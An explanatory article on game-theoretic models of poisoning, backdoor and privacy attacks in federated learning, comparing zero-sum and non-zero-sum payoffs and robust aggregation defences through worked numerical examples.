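# Zero-sum and non-zero-sum games between attackers and defenders in federated learning

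## Federated learning, its attackers and the language of games

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send the trained copy, without the records, to a central computer that merges the copies into one. The central computer cannot check the copies against the data behind them, so a dishonest contributor can spoil the result. A curious recipient may also reconstruct a contributor's data from the copy it sends. Security researchers often analyse both problems as games in the mathematical sense, where each party's result depends on what another party chooses. A common simplification is to treat the game as zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Non-zero-sum games drop this condition, which can change both the predicted attacks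 and the recommended defence.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name and described the standard procedure, with phone keyboards and photo collections as their examples. They called the participants clients and the coordinating computer the server. The shared model, which they called the global model, is in practice a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training proceeds in rounds:

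1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes, which shifts the parameters a little.
3. Each client sends its shifted parameters back. This is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If K clients take part, client k holds n_k training examples, and n is the total over all K, then

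$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where the term on the far right stands for the parameters that client k returns in round t. Take three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples, and suppose that for one particular parameter they return the values 1, 2 and 3. The server computes 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5. Now let the smallest client lie and return −24. The average falls to zero, although that client holds only a tenth of the data. Nothing in the formula limits how far one client can drag the result.

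A single attacker's initial influence depends on the kind of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device from cross-silo training. Cross-device training, which Google uses for its mobile keyboard, involves millions or even billions of phones, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in a typical round. Cross-silo training involves two to a hundred organisations. In a consortium of four hospitals, for example, one dishonest member can hold 40% of the data.

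### Three conflicts

Attacks on federated learning come in many technical varieties, but for a game what counts is what the attacker wants. Three cases are enough.

In general poisoning, a client tries to raise the global model's overall error. It may corrupt its training data, for example by mislabeling it, or skip training and write a harmful update directly. A larger error is a success for the client and a loss for the server, so their interests are almost exactly opposed.

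A backdoor is a narrower kind of poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to err only on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, such as a mark on a road sign. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classes backdoors as targeted attacks, which damage one task and leave the others alone. If the model failed everywhere, the operator would probably notice and refuse to deploy it, so the attacker, like the defender, wants it to work well on ordinary inputs.

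In the third conflict, the server attacks and the clients defend. A semi-honest server, which many papers call "honest but curious", runs the training as agreed but tries to infer the clients' private data from the updates it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind most deployed systems. A server that falsifies the averaging, for example by dropping some clients' updates, is a more aggressive opponent. How much an update reveals depends on the model. McMahan and colleagues noted an extreme case in which a simple text model represents a message by the words it contains, so the non-zero entries in a client's update can show exactly which words the user typed. Both the semi-honest server and the clients still want the global model to be accurate.

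### Robust aggregation

The server's main defence against poisoning clients is to replace the average with an aggregation rule that is harder to skew. The literature calls clients that may send anything "Byzantine", and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) defines the task of a robust aggregation rule as giving a good estimate of the honest clients' updates when Byzantine ones are mixed in. Most such rules assume that fewer than half of the updates are malicious.

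The simplest robust aggregation rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter separately. With the returned values −24, 2 and 3 it gives 2, so the attacker who sent −24 achieves little. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum selects the single update closest to its nearest neighbours, while the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping keeps every update but pulls any that is more than a set distance from a reference point back to that distance.

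All of these rules rely on distance, but an honest client's update can also be far from the others. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example in which an odd number of honest clients hold values that alternate between +1 and −1. The true mean is about zero, but Krum and both kinds of median return +1 or −1, which amounts to ignoring nearly half of the participants. The paper also reports an experiment in which 20 clients, with no attacker, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on data where each digit was rarer than the one before. Every rule came within about a percentage point of plain averaging when the clients' data were alike. When the data differed, plain averaging still reached 98.75% accuracy, while Krum fell to 89.90%, the geometric median to 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.36%.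 The less accurate models had learned the two or three most common digits and neglected the rest.

That dataset was built to be lopsided, but a milder form of the effect also appears in real hospital data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured how much influence each hospital kept under each rule when nobody attacked. Among four hospitals with heart-disease records, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping all cut the influence of the Swiss hospital, which had 30 training patients, to between 49% and 66% of an equal share. Among six centres with images of skin lesions, the median and the geometric median instead cut the influence of the largest centre to less than half of an equal share, and the median lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 44.3%. The hospitals that lost influence all sent unusual updates. Centred clipping barely reduced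 accuracy on any of the datasets, so the damage is not inevitable, though the study used simple models and very small federations.

One remedy, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, is to average the updates in small random groups and then apply the robust rule to the group averages, which resemble each other more than single updates do. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group's average, so with groups of two the malicious share can double. Privacy protection can also interfere with robust rules. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, helps protect clients from a spying server by hiding their individual updates. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that this often rules out a median or a trimmed mean, because the server needs the separate updates to compute either.

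A server that switches to a robust rule may therefore be worse off in rounds when nobody attacks. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what attackers are likely to do, which in turn depends on the defence they expect.

### A small game

Game theory deals with this kind of circularity. A game has players, here a server and one attacking client. Each player chooses from a set of actions, and the combination of their choices determines each player's payoff, a number that player tries to maximize. Honest clients are usually not players in these models because they just follow the protocol.

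Suppose the server can aggregate updates by the median or the plain average, and the attacker can send either a crude update, far from all the others, or a stealthy one within the honest clients' normal spread. The payoffs below are invented and can be read as percentage points of accuracy, with the server's first and the attacker's second.

| | Crude attack | Stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Median** | −1, 1 | −5, 5 |
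| **Average** | −9, 9 | −3, 3 |

The median does well against crude attacks but can do worse than plain averaging against stealthy ones. In the heart-disease federation, Malkani tested a stealthy attack that stays one standard deviation from the honest mean. It lowered the worst-served honest hospital's score by 9.5 points under the median but made no clear difference to it under plain averaging.

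A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If the server uses the median, the attacker's best response is stealth, which gives a payoff of 5 instead of 1. The server then does better by switching to the average, the attacker does better by switching to a crude attack, and the server does better by returning to the median. No pair of fixed actions is stable, because one player can always gain by switching.

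The players can escape the cycle by choosing at random. A mixed strategy assigns a fixed probability to each action. Suppose the server uses the median with probability p. A crude attack then earns the attacker an average of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9 = 9 − 8p, and a stealthy attack earns 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p. At p = 0.6, both attacks earn 4.2, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. Similarly, if the attacker chooses the crude attack with probability 0.2, the server loses 4.2 on average whichever rule it picks. These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies.

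A Nash equilibrium fits players who choose without seeing each other's choice, but an attacker may already know the server's aggregation rule because the operator has published it. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and gives its best response. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader anticipates that response in choosing its commitment. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models the defence of mobile networks this way, with a defender that publicly commits to a design and an attacker that then chooses its route and effort. In the table, a server that had to announce one fixed rule would announce the median and lose 5. If it could instead announce the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and make the random draw afterwards, it would lose 4.2, as before. In some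 other games, the leader gains an advantage by committing first.

### Changing one entry

The payoffs in every cell of the table add up to zero, which is what makes the game zero-sum. Suppose now that the attacker is itself a hospital. It wants to skew the model in its own favour, but it also uses the model on its own patients, and a crude attack on an undefended average would wreck the model for everyone. Its payoff in that one cell drops from 9 to −1:

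| | Crude attack | Stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Median** | −1, 1 | −5, 5 |
| **Average** | −9, **−1** | −3, 3 |

Both players now lose in the lower left cell. One such cell is enough to make the game non-zero-sum, even though the payoffs in each of the other three cells still add up to zero.

Stealth now gives the attacker a higher payoff whichever rule the server uses (5 rather than 1 under one rule, 3 rather than −1 under the other), so the attacker never attacks crudely. The server's best response to stealth is the plain average. In the new equilibrium, neither player mixes strategies, and the server loses 3.

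A server that does not know about the change goes on playing the first table, using the median 60% of the time and expecting one attack in five to be crude. Because all the attacks are stealthy, its expected loss is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. This is no more than it planned for, because an optimal zero-sum strategy caps the expected loss whatever the attacker wants. But it is 1.2 points more than necessary, because the server is still guarding against crude attacks, which nobody intends to make. The server could not detect this mistake from its average loss, which would match the 4.2 it expected.

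A zero-sum model assumes that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. If that assumption is false, the model can predict the wrong attack and recommend the wrong defence, and any estimate of the attacker's gain based on the defender's loss may also be wrong.

Current research uses both zero-sum and non-zero-sum games. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) looks for a saddle point, the zero-sum form of equilibrium, between a server and clients that plant backdoors. In its simplified game, each attacker maximises the intensity of its poisoning multiplied by the weight that the server gives to its update. The formula has no term for accuracy on ordinary inputs, although a backdoor attacker has reason to care about it. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and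 colleagues (2026) instead subtract a cost from the defender's payoff for defending and from the attacker's payoff for attacking. When both act, their payoffs add up to minus the sum of the two costs, because neither player's cost is a gain for the other.

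## What a zero-sum model assumes and guarantees

In the first version of the game between server and attacker, the server could randomise to keep its expected loss to at most 4.2 points, and the attacker could randomise to guarantee an expected gain of at least 4.2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two values are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This result, the minimax theorem, is the main argument for modelling a security problem as a zero-sum game.

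### The minimax theorem

Suppose first that neither player can randomise. The server can limit its loss to 5 by using the median, and the attacker can guarantee a gain of at least 3 by using stealth, which leaves a gap of 2 between the two guarantees.

Random choice closes the gap. Let L be the table of the server's losses, p the probabilities with which the server chooses its actions, and q the attacker's probabilities. The expected loss is pᵀLq, and the theorem states that

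$$\min_p \max_q \; p^\top L q \;=\; \max_q \min_p \; p^\top L q \;=\; v$$

On the left, the server commits to its probabilities first and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack. On the right, the attacker commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player who can randomise loses nothing by moving first, and the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria give the same payoffs. The value of the game, v, is 4.2 here.

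The value can be found with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all linear. For the server in the example, with p now the probability of using the median, the program minimises v subject to 9 − 8p ≤ v (the expected loss to a crude attack) and 3 + 2p ≤ v (the expected loss to a stealthy one). The solution is p = 0.6 and v = 4.2. A larger game has one more unknown for each added defence and one more inequality for each added attack. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) writes the server's and attacker's problems as a primal-dual pair, meaning two linear programs with the same optimal value. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the minimax theorem and the duality theorem of linear programming are equivalent. The method needs a finite table, however. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games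 and Conic Programs* (2023) describes equilibria as harder to find when both players have infinitely many actions, for instance when an attacker can poison any fraction of its data.

In a zero-sum game, the players also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. *The relation between eigenvalue/eigenvector and matrix game* (2020) proves that two strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when each is optimal for its own player. If a game has several equilibria, the server can therefore take its strategy from one and the attacker from another, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same value. This can fail in other games. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

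### Why the worst case is defensible

The server's linear program contains only the server's own losses, not the attacker's motives, so the cap of 4.2 holds against a saboteur, a competitor or a participant with faulty software, and also when there is no attacker. The server's operator can therefore choose the minimax strategy without assuming that attackers value the server's losses for their own sake. An operator who doesn't know what attackers want may choose it because it has the best guarantee. Game theorists call this guarantee the player's security level, the highest expected payoff a player can secure whatever the other does. The server's security level here is −4.2.

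An operator has good reason to use a zero-sum model even when it describes the attacker badly, because the operator can measure how much an attack reduces accuracy but can hardly measure what a backdoor is worth to an unknown client.

The guarantee holds only if the table includes every attack available to the attacker, since an attack outside it may do more damage than v. The cap also applies only to the average loss over the server's random draws, so a server that draws plain averaging against a crude attack still loses 9. A cap on the average may therefore be of little use when a training run produces a single model.

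Above all, the numbers in the table must be the server's real losses. If a modeller constructs a zero-sum game by working out what the server loses in each outcome and counting that as the attacker's gain, the minimax strategy limits the server's losses. But the modeller can also start from the attacker's success rate and count that as the server's loss. The minimax strategy then limits the success of attacks, but not how much accuracy or money, or how many honest clients, the server gives up to achieve this.

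### Weighting clients by suspicion

*FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a minimax game to design a defence against backdoors. The server gives each client a "genuine score" between 0 and 1 and weights the client's update by it. To compute the scores, the server needs a small set of clean data, which may come from a different task. In each round, it averages all the updates into a trial model, which will probably contain the backdoor if there is one. It then applies an existing tool to this model to guess the trigger pattern and the class the attacker wants it to produce. The server adds the guessed trigger to its clean images and runs them through each client's model. If a model assigns 95 of 100 such images to the suspected class, the client's score is 0.05.

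The attacker controls several clients and chooses the trigger and the fraction of training examples that each client poisons. More poison makes the backdoor stronger but lowers the client's score. With s for the scores, r for the poisoned fractions and c for a constant, the quantity that the server minimises and the attacker maximises is

$$\sum_{\text{compromised}} s_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{honest}} s_j \;+\; c \sum_{\text{compromised}} r_i$$

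The second sum penalizes the server when its guess lowers honest clients' scores. The third sum belongs only to the attacker's goal. Jia and colleagues add it to the server's goal too, arguing that this leaves the server's best guess unchanged because the guess cannot affect r once the updates have arrived. Before this addition, the game is what game theorists call strategically zero-sum, meaning that its payoffs do not add to zero but its best responses are those of a zero-sum game.

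The minimax theorem does not provide a guarantee for this defence, because neither player solves the game exactly. The server does not know which clients belong in which sum, so it relies on the trial model. The attacker does not know the server's guess and estimates its scores with its own trigger. (Minimax problems with neural networks are in any case hard to solve.) Jia and colleagues instead prove a separate theorem, which bounds the distance between the global model trained under attack, Θ, and the one that the same defence would produce without an attack, Θ_c. After many rounds,

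$$\lVert \Theta - \Theta_c \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\gamma(1+\eta L+2\eta\gamma)}+2\eta r M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu+2\eta\gamma+\eta^2L^2+2\eta^2L\gamma}}$$

Here η is the server's learning rate and r is the largest total, in any round, of the compromised clients' poisoned fractions. γ bounds a similar total in which each fraction counts in proportion to the client's share of the scores, multiplied by M. The other constants come from the assumptions:

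- The training loss is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ, and its slope changes at a rate of at most L.
- The slope never exceeds M.
- Each client's share of the scores under attack stays between 1 − r and 1 + r times its share without an attack.
- μ is larger than 2γ, and the learning rate is small enough.

If nobody poisons anything, r and γ are zero and so is the bound. For serious attacks, the bound guarantees little. The theorem requires convex losses, but Jia and colleagues tested the defence on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The first two assumptions alone also imply that any two models lie within 2M/μ of each other. Since the bound is never smaller than 2rM/μ, it is informative only when r is below 1. In that case, the third assumption requires every compromised client to keep part of its original share. In the experiments, the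 compromised clients' scores fell to almost exactly zero after a few rounds, so the theorem does not explain why the defence worked.

The experiments are more convincing. Ten clients, six of them controlled by the attacker, trained an image classifier for 200 rounds. The table gives results on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for the case where the clients' data were alike and the compromised clients magnified their updates.

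| | Accuracy on clean images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 81.08% | 8.39% |
| Plain averaging | 80.51% | 99.80% |
| Median | 80.17% | 99.82% |
| FLTrust | 75.71% | 99.46% |
| FedGame | 74.81% | 8.92% |

The median's failure is unsurprising because it assumes that most clients are honest. FLTrust is a fairer comparison because it also uses clean data on the server. On handwritten digits with eight of ten clients compromised, the backdoor succeeded 9.84% of the time under FedGame and 99.95% under FLTrust. An attacker that optimised the trigger's appearance raised FedGame's rate only to 12.43%. But on the photographs, FedGame's accuracy was about six points below that of plain averaging without an attack, probably in part because the server was learning from only four clients. The objective penalises the server for distrusting honest clients but has no term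 for accuracy, so the game cannot show whether the lower backdoor success rate was worth the loss of accuracy.

### The harshest penalty allowed

The defence in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, which its developers call FedBBA, goes further in leaving out the server's costs. Its server also weights clients by suspicion. It looks for statistical outliers among the updates and keeps a reputation for each client, which rises or falls with the client's behaviour. In the game, the attacker chooses the fraction ρ of data that each malicious client poisons, and the server chooses a single number λ, the strength of the penalty on suspicious updates. Client i then receives the weight

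$$w_i = \frac{R_i+\theta-\lambda\rho_i}{\sum_j (R_j+\theta-\lambda\rho_j)}$$

where R is the client's reputation and θ a constant. The attacker maximises the sum of w × ρ over the malicious clients, and the server minimises the same sum.

To find the equilibrium, the developers treat the denominator as a constant. Ignoring that constant, a malicious client with R + θ = 1 gets a payoff of ρ − λρ² from poisoning a fraction ρ of its data. If λ is at least one half, the client does best by poisoning a fraction 1/(2λ), for a payoff of 1/(4λ). If λ is smaller, it does best by poisoning everything. Raising λ from 1 to 2 reduces the poisoned fraction from a half to a quarter and the payoff from 0.25 to 0.125. Since a larger λ always lowers the attacker's payoff, the server chooses the largest value it is allowed. The developers prove that this simplified game has an equilibrium using Sion's theorem,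 which extends von Neumann's result to some games with infinitely many actions. For the game with the exact weights, they claim only an approximate equilibrium.

The server chooses the harshest penalty because harshness has no downside in the model. The sum that the server minimises covers only malicious clients, so it ignores any weight that honest clients lose. Adding a term for that loss would not change the server's choice, because honest clients have ρ = 0 in the formula and λ does not reduce their weight. Their share of the total weight even rises as malicious clients lose theirs. The model would also need to include false alarms, in which honest clients' updates look partly poisoned. One such client is the small Swiss hospital in Malkani's study, which lost influence under several robust rules because its updates were unusual.

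Suppose false alarms add 0.1λ to the server's loss, an invented figure in the same units as the attacker's payoff. The server's total loss is then 1/(4λ) + 0.1λ, which is 0.35 at λ = 1, falls to a minimum of about 0.32 near λ = 1.6 and rises to 0.46 at λ = 4. If the largest permitted value is 4, the server's best choice in the original model is 4, although raising λ above about 1.6 increases the loss from false alarms by more than it reduces the attacker's payoff. That choice would be the same even if the loss from false alarms were ten times as large.

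The developers note that a larger λ risks false positives, and propose tuning its maximum in practice to balance detection against harm to honest clients. Whoever sets the maximum therefore decides the trade-off that the game appears to resolve, and the equilibrium is no help in choosing that value.

The reported results are good at the one setting tested, λ = 1. The developers simulated 300 clients that learned to recognise traffic signs, with 40 taking part in each round and up to 30% of those malicious. On German signs with a single trigger, the backdoor succeeded 10.8% of the time after 100 rounds, compared with 100% without a defence and 42.4% and 55.8% under two rival defences. Accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 95.5% for the undefended model. On Belgian signs the backdoor succeeded 1.1% of the time, and accuracy was 1.3 points below the undefended model's. Nothing in these averages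 suggests that the penalty was too harsh, though harm to a few unusual clients might not show up in them. Testing the prediction that a harsher penalty is better would require comparing several values of λ. Backdoor success also varied irregularly between 16% and 45% when the developers changed a setting outside the game, which controls how the reputation formula balances past behaviour against the variability of updates.

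### When an unusable model counts as a success

In *Strategic safeguarding*, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) studied a backdoor game outside federated learning, in which one network learns handwritten digits from a single dataset. The attacker overlays a faint wave or ramp pattern on training images of the digit 3, so that the network learns to read other digits as a 3 when they carry the pattern. The attacker chooses the pattern's strength during training and again during use, and in some versions also the share of threes to poison. The defender estimates the pattern and chooses how strongly to subtract it from incoming images, but subtracting too much damages clean images.

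Both players want the network to be accurate, the defender because it needs a working product and the attacker because the defender will otherwise discard the network. Kallas and colleagues build this shared interest into a zero-sum payoff. The attacker's payoff is its success rate if the network's accuracy exceeds 90%, and zero if not. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. The payoffs leave out the costs of attacking and defending, which Kallas and colleagues regard as minor. They limited each choice to a list of values, trained a network for each combination to fill in the payoff table, and solved the game by linear programming.

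In the version with a wave pattern and half of the threes poisoned, both players randomize. The attacker uses an almost invisible pattern about 91% of the time and the strongest one about 7% of the time. The defender subtracts weakly in 72% of cases and at full strength in 27%. The value of the game is about 0.105, and accuracy after the defence is 96%. The backdoor hardly works at this equilibrium, because the network reads 11.5% of patterned images as a 3, compared with 10.6% of clean ones. Giving the defender more options can help it. In a version where the attacker chose the share of threes to poison, letting the defender also choose how often to clean an image lowered the value against the wave pattern from about 0.108 to 0.064.

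When the attacker poisons only 5% of the threes, the defender always subtracts at full strength and the attacker uses the faintest pattern available. Accuracy falls to 81%, the defender does not deploy the network, and both players receive zero. Kallas and colleagues count this kind of outcome as a win for the defender, which is correct within the game because zero is the defender's highest possible payoff. But a network of the same design classifies 99% of digits correctly without an attack, and the attacker's payoff in this version peaks at slightly above 0.14, so the defender has given up a good classifier to avoid an attack that would seldom have succeeded.

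The minimax theorem holds here, but it bounds only the quantity in the table, which is the success rate of attacks on deployed networks. A defender can always reduce that rate to zero by deploying nothing. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-sum framework does not fully capture cases where both sides lose, such as a defence that degrades the whole system. They plan non-zero-sum versions for federated learning, where attackers may also care about avoiding detection.

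### What cannot happen in a zero-sum game

To attack a federated learning system, an attacker has to take over devices or register false clients, and it risks exclusion. In a zero-sum game, any loss to the attacker is an equal gain for the server, so the server would benefit from provoking attacks that take more effort. Modellers usually avoid this absurd result by leaving the attacker's effort and risk out of the model, but then the attacker has no reason not to attack. In the FedBBA game, a larger penalty λ makes a malicious client poison less of its data, but no finite penalty makes it stop. A client with R + θ = 1 still poisons 5% of its data when λ is 10.

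A zero-sum model can include the server's loss from running a defence only by counting it as a gain for the attacker. The server's guarantee still holds, because its own losses are correct, but the prediction about the attacker may be wrong. Suppose that a defence loses the server 3 points in every round and stops an attack that would otherwise lose it 5. The zero-sum strategy is always to defend and lose 3. If the attacker would gain 5 from the attack but lose 6 by carrying it out, a rational attacker never attacks, and the server could leave the defence off and lose nothing. The zero-sum table leaves out the 6, so the server cannot tell from it that the defence loses more than it saves.

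Finally, no outcome of a zero-sum game can be bad for both players. If a hospital's crude attack ruins a model that the hospital itself relies on, a zero-sum payoff table still counts the server's loss of 9 as the hospital's gain, so it predicts crude attacks that the hospital would not make.

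## Costs of attack and defence

Adding a fixed cost for attacking and another for defending, as in the game by Sagduyu and colleagues, can completely change the predicted behaviour. Many games with such costs still have the same equilibrium strategies as some zero-sum game, but not the same as the zero-sum game obtained by ignoring the costs.

### The two-by-two cost game

Sagduyu and colleagues designed their game for vehicles that exchange radio messages about their position and speed. Some messages are false, and the vehicles jointly train a classifier to recognise them. Each vehicle averages its model with those of the vehicles it can reach, because there is no central server. The attacker compromises some vehicles and alters a tenth of the genuine messages in their training data to look like false ones, but keeps the label "genuine". The classifier learns to accept false messages that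 have the same features. The defence searches the training data for messages that look false despite their label, relabels the most suspicious ones and discards some of the others.

In the experiments, the attack succeeded more often as more vehicles were compromised, but the defence kept the attack's success rate low. Accuracy on unaltered messages was about the same with and without the defence, so Sagduyu and colleagues left accuracy out of the payoffs.

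In the game, the defender chooses whether to defend and the attacker chooses whether to attack, each without seeing the other's choice. Let s₀ be the attack's success rate against an undefended system and s₁ its lower success rate against a defended one. The attacker pays c_A to attack and the defender pays c_D to defend. With the defender's payoff first, the table is:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
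| **Defend** | −s₁ − c_D, s₁ − c_A | −c_D, 0 |
| **Don't defend** | −s₀, s₀ − c_A | 0, 0 |

The attacker's best response is to attack whenever the success rate exceeds the cost of attacking. If there is an attack, the defender's best response is to defend when the cost of defence, c_D, is less than Δ = s₀ − s₁, the amount by which the defence reduces the success rate. If there is no attack, the defender does better by not defending.

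Suppose that the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% of the time with it, that attacking costs 0.4 and that defending costs 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The table becomes:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | −0.3, −0.2 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Don't defend** | −0.8, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. If the system is defended, the attacker stays away, so the defender is wasting money and has reason to drop the defence. Attacking then becomes worthwhile again.

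The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies. Defending costs 0.1 every time and saves 0.6 when an attack comes, so the defender is indifferent if the probability of attack is

$$p_A=\frac{c_D}{\Delta}=\frac{0.1}{0.6}=\frac{1}{6}$$

The attacker is indifferent if its average success rate equals its cost of 0.4, which happens when the defender defends with probability

$$p_D=\frac{s_0-c_A}{\Delta}=\frac{0.4}{0.6}=\frac{2}{3}$$

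The attacker's expected payoff is then 0 and the defender's is about −0.133. Half of the defender's loss comes from successful attacks and half from the cost of defending.

In one case out of nine, the attacker attacks while the defender defends, and their payoffs are −0.2 and −0.3. A zero-sum model that leaves out the costs predicts that both players act every time. Without a cost, the attacker always attacks because it gains something whether the defender defends (0.2) or not (0.8). The defender always defends because that reduces its loss from 0.8 to 0.2. The model therefore predicts that 20% of opportunities end in a successful attack, compared with 6.7% in the game with costs.

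Other costs lead to other equilibria:

| Cost of attack | Cost of defence | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Above s₀ | Any | No attack and no defence |
| Below s₀ | Above Δ | Attack without defence |
| Below s₁ | Below Δ | Attack and defence |
| Between s₁ and s₀ | Below Δ | Both players randomise |

The zero-sum prediction is correct in the third row. If attacking cost less than 0.2 in the example, the players would behave as if there were no costs, although their payoffs would be lower. To judge whether a zero-sum model is good enough, an operator therefore needs to compare the cost of an attack with its chance of success against the defended system.

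### What deters an attack

In the mixed equilibrium, the probability of attack depends on the cost of defence, and the probability of defence depends on the cost of attack, because each player must randomise so that the other is indifferent.

Suppose that better security makes vehicles harder to compromise and raises the cost of attack from 0.4 to 0.6. The attacker still attacks with probability 1/6, but the defender's probability of defending falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so the share of opportunities that end in a successful attack rises from 6.7% to 10%. The defender's savings on defence equal its added losses from attacks, and its payoff stays at −0.133. Halving the cost of defence to 0.05 is more useful, because it halves both the probability of attack and the defender's loss.

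Improving the defence also makes attacks rarer, but it can't eliminate them. Even with a perfect defence (s₁ = 0), the attacker in the original example would still attack an eighth of the time. If the attacker never attacked in equilibrium, the defender would have no reason to bear the cost of defending. The attacker would then face an undefended system, and would refrain from attacking it only if the cost of an attack, c_A, were at least s₀, which is 0.8 in the example.

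This argument assumes that defending has a cost, that the defender knows what an attack costs, and that the players choose simultaneously. A defender who could visibly commit to defending might deter the attack even if the attack cost were lower.

Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that a defence with a larger Δ moves the system towards having no attacks. Their formulas support this for the mixed equilibrium, where the probability of attack, c_D/Δ, falls as Δ grows. But a larger Δ does not widen the range of costs in which attacks never happen, because the boundary of that range is s₀, which the defence does not affect.

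### A test for strategically zero-sum games

Although both players can lose in the cost game, its equilibrium strategies are those of a zero-sum game, and there is a general test for this property. Let A(x, y) be the attacker's payoff and D(x, y) the defender's when the attacker chooses action x and the defender chooses action y. A game passes if there is a positive number γ for which

$$A(x,y)+\gamma D(x,y)=f(x)+g(y)$$

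where f depends only on the attacker's action and g only on the defender's. The equivalent zero-sum game gives the attacker the payoff

$$Z(x,y)=A(x,y)-g(y)=f(x)-\gamma D(x,y)$$

and the defender −Z(x, y). The proof takes three lines:

1. Z differs from A only by g(y), which the attacker cannot influence, so the attacker's best responses are the same under both.
2. −Z is D multiplied by a positive number, minus f(x), which the defender cannot influence, so the defender's best responses are also the same.
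3. Since both players' best responses are the same, the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

The argument covers mixed strategies too, because averaging over a player's random choices does not give the other player any influence over them.

In the cost game, the two payoffs always add up to minus the costs incurred. This sum is −c_A if the attacker attacks, plus −c_D if the defender defends, so the game passes with γ = 1. Removing g from the attacker's payoff gives the following zero-sum table for the example:

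| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| **Don't defend** | −0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

This game has the same solution, with an attack probability of 1/6 and a defence probability of 2/3. However, its payoffs credit the defender with the attack cost of 0.4 whenever the attacker attacks, and the attacker with the defence cost of 0.1 whenever the defender defends. Neither player receives these credits in reality, but they don't affect the solution because neither can change its own credit by changing its action.

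The credits do affect the guarantee that comes with a zero-sum game. Defending two thirds of the time limits the defender's loss to the value of the new game, about 0.067, but this figure includes the credit for the attacker's expenses. Without the credit, the defender's loss against a saboteur who ignores the cost and always attacks is ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.8, or about 0.467. Always defending would limit the real loss to 0.3, which makes −0.3 the defender's security level in this game. An operator who uses the equilibrium strategy therefore relies on the attacker to care about costs, and one who wants protection against any attacker should always defend.

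A cost of defence alone would not cause this problem. If attacking had no cost, f would be zero and the defender's payoff in the zero-sum game would be its real payoff (up to the factor γ), so the guarantee would still hold. Equivalence also does not preserve the zero-sum property that moving first brings no advantage. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives an example of a strategically zero-sum game in which a leader gains by committing.

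### How to apply the test to a table

When each player has two actions, the test compares how much each player's incentive changes with the other's action. In the example, defending lowers the attacker's gain from attacking by 0.6, from 0.4 to −0.2, and attacking raises the defender's gain from defending by 0.6, from −0.1 to 0.5. The changes have opposite signs, so some positive multiple of one cancels the other, and here that multiple is 1. The fixed costs drop out of both differences, so they cannot affect the result.

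When the two drivers meet on a narrow road, each gains more from keeping left if the other also keeps left. Both changes in gain are positive, so multiplying either by a positive number cannot make them cancel. The drivers want to coordinate, while each player in the cost game wants to do what the other does not expect. The costs of the players' own actions can deter attacks or make a defence not worthwhile, but they do not give the players a shared interest in coordinating.

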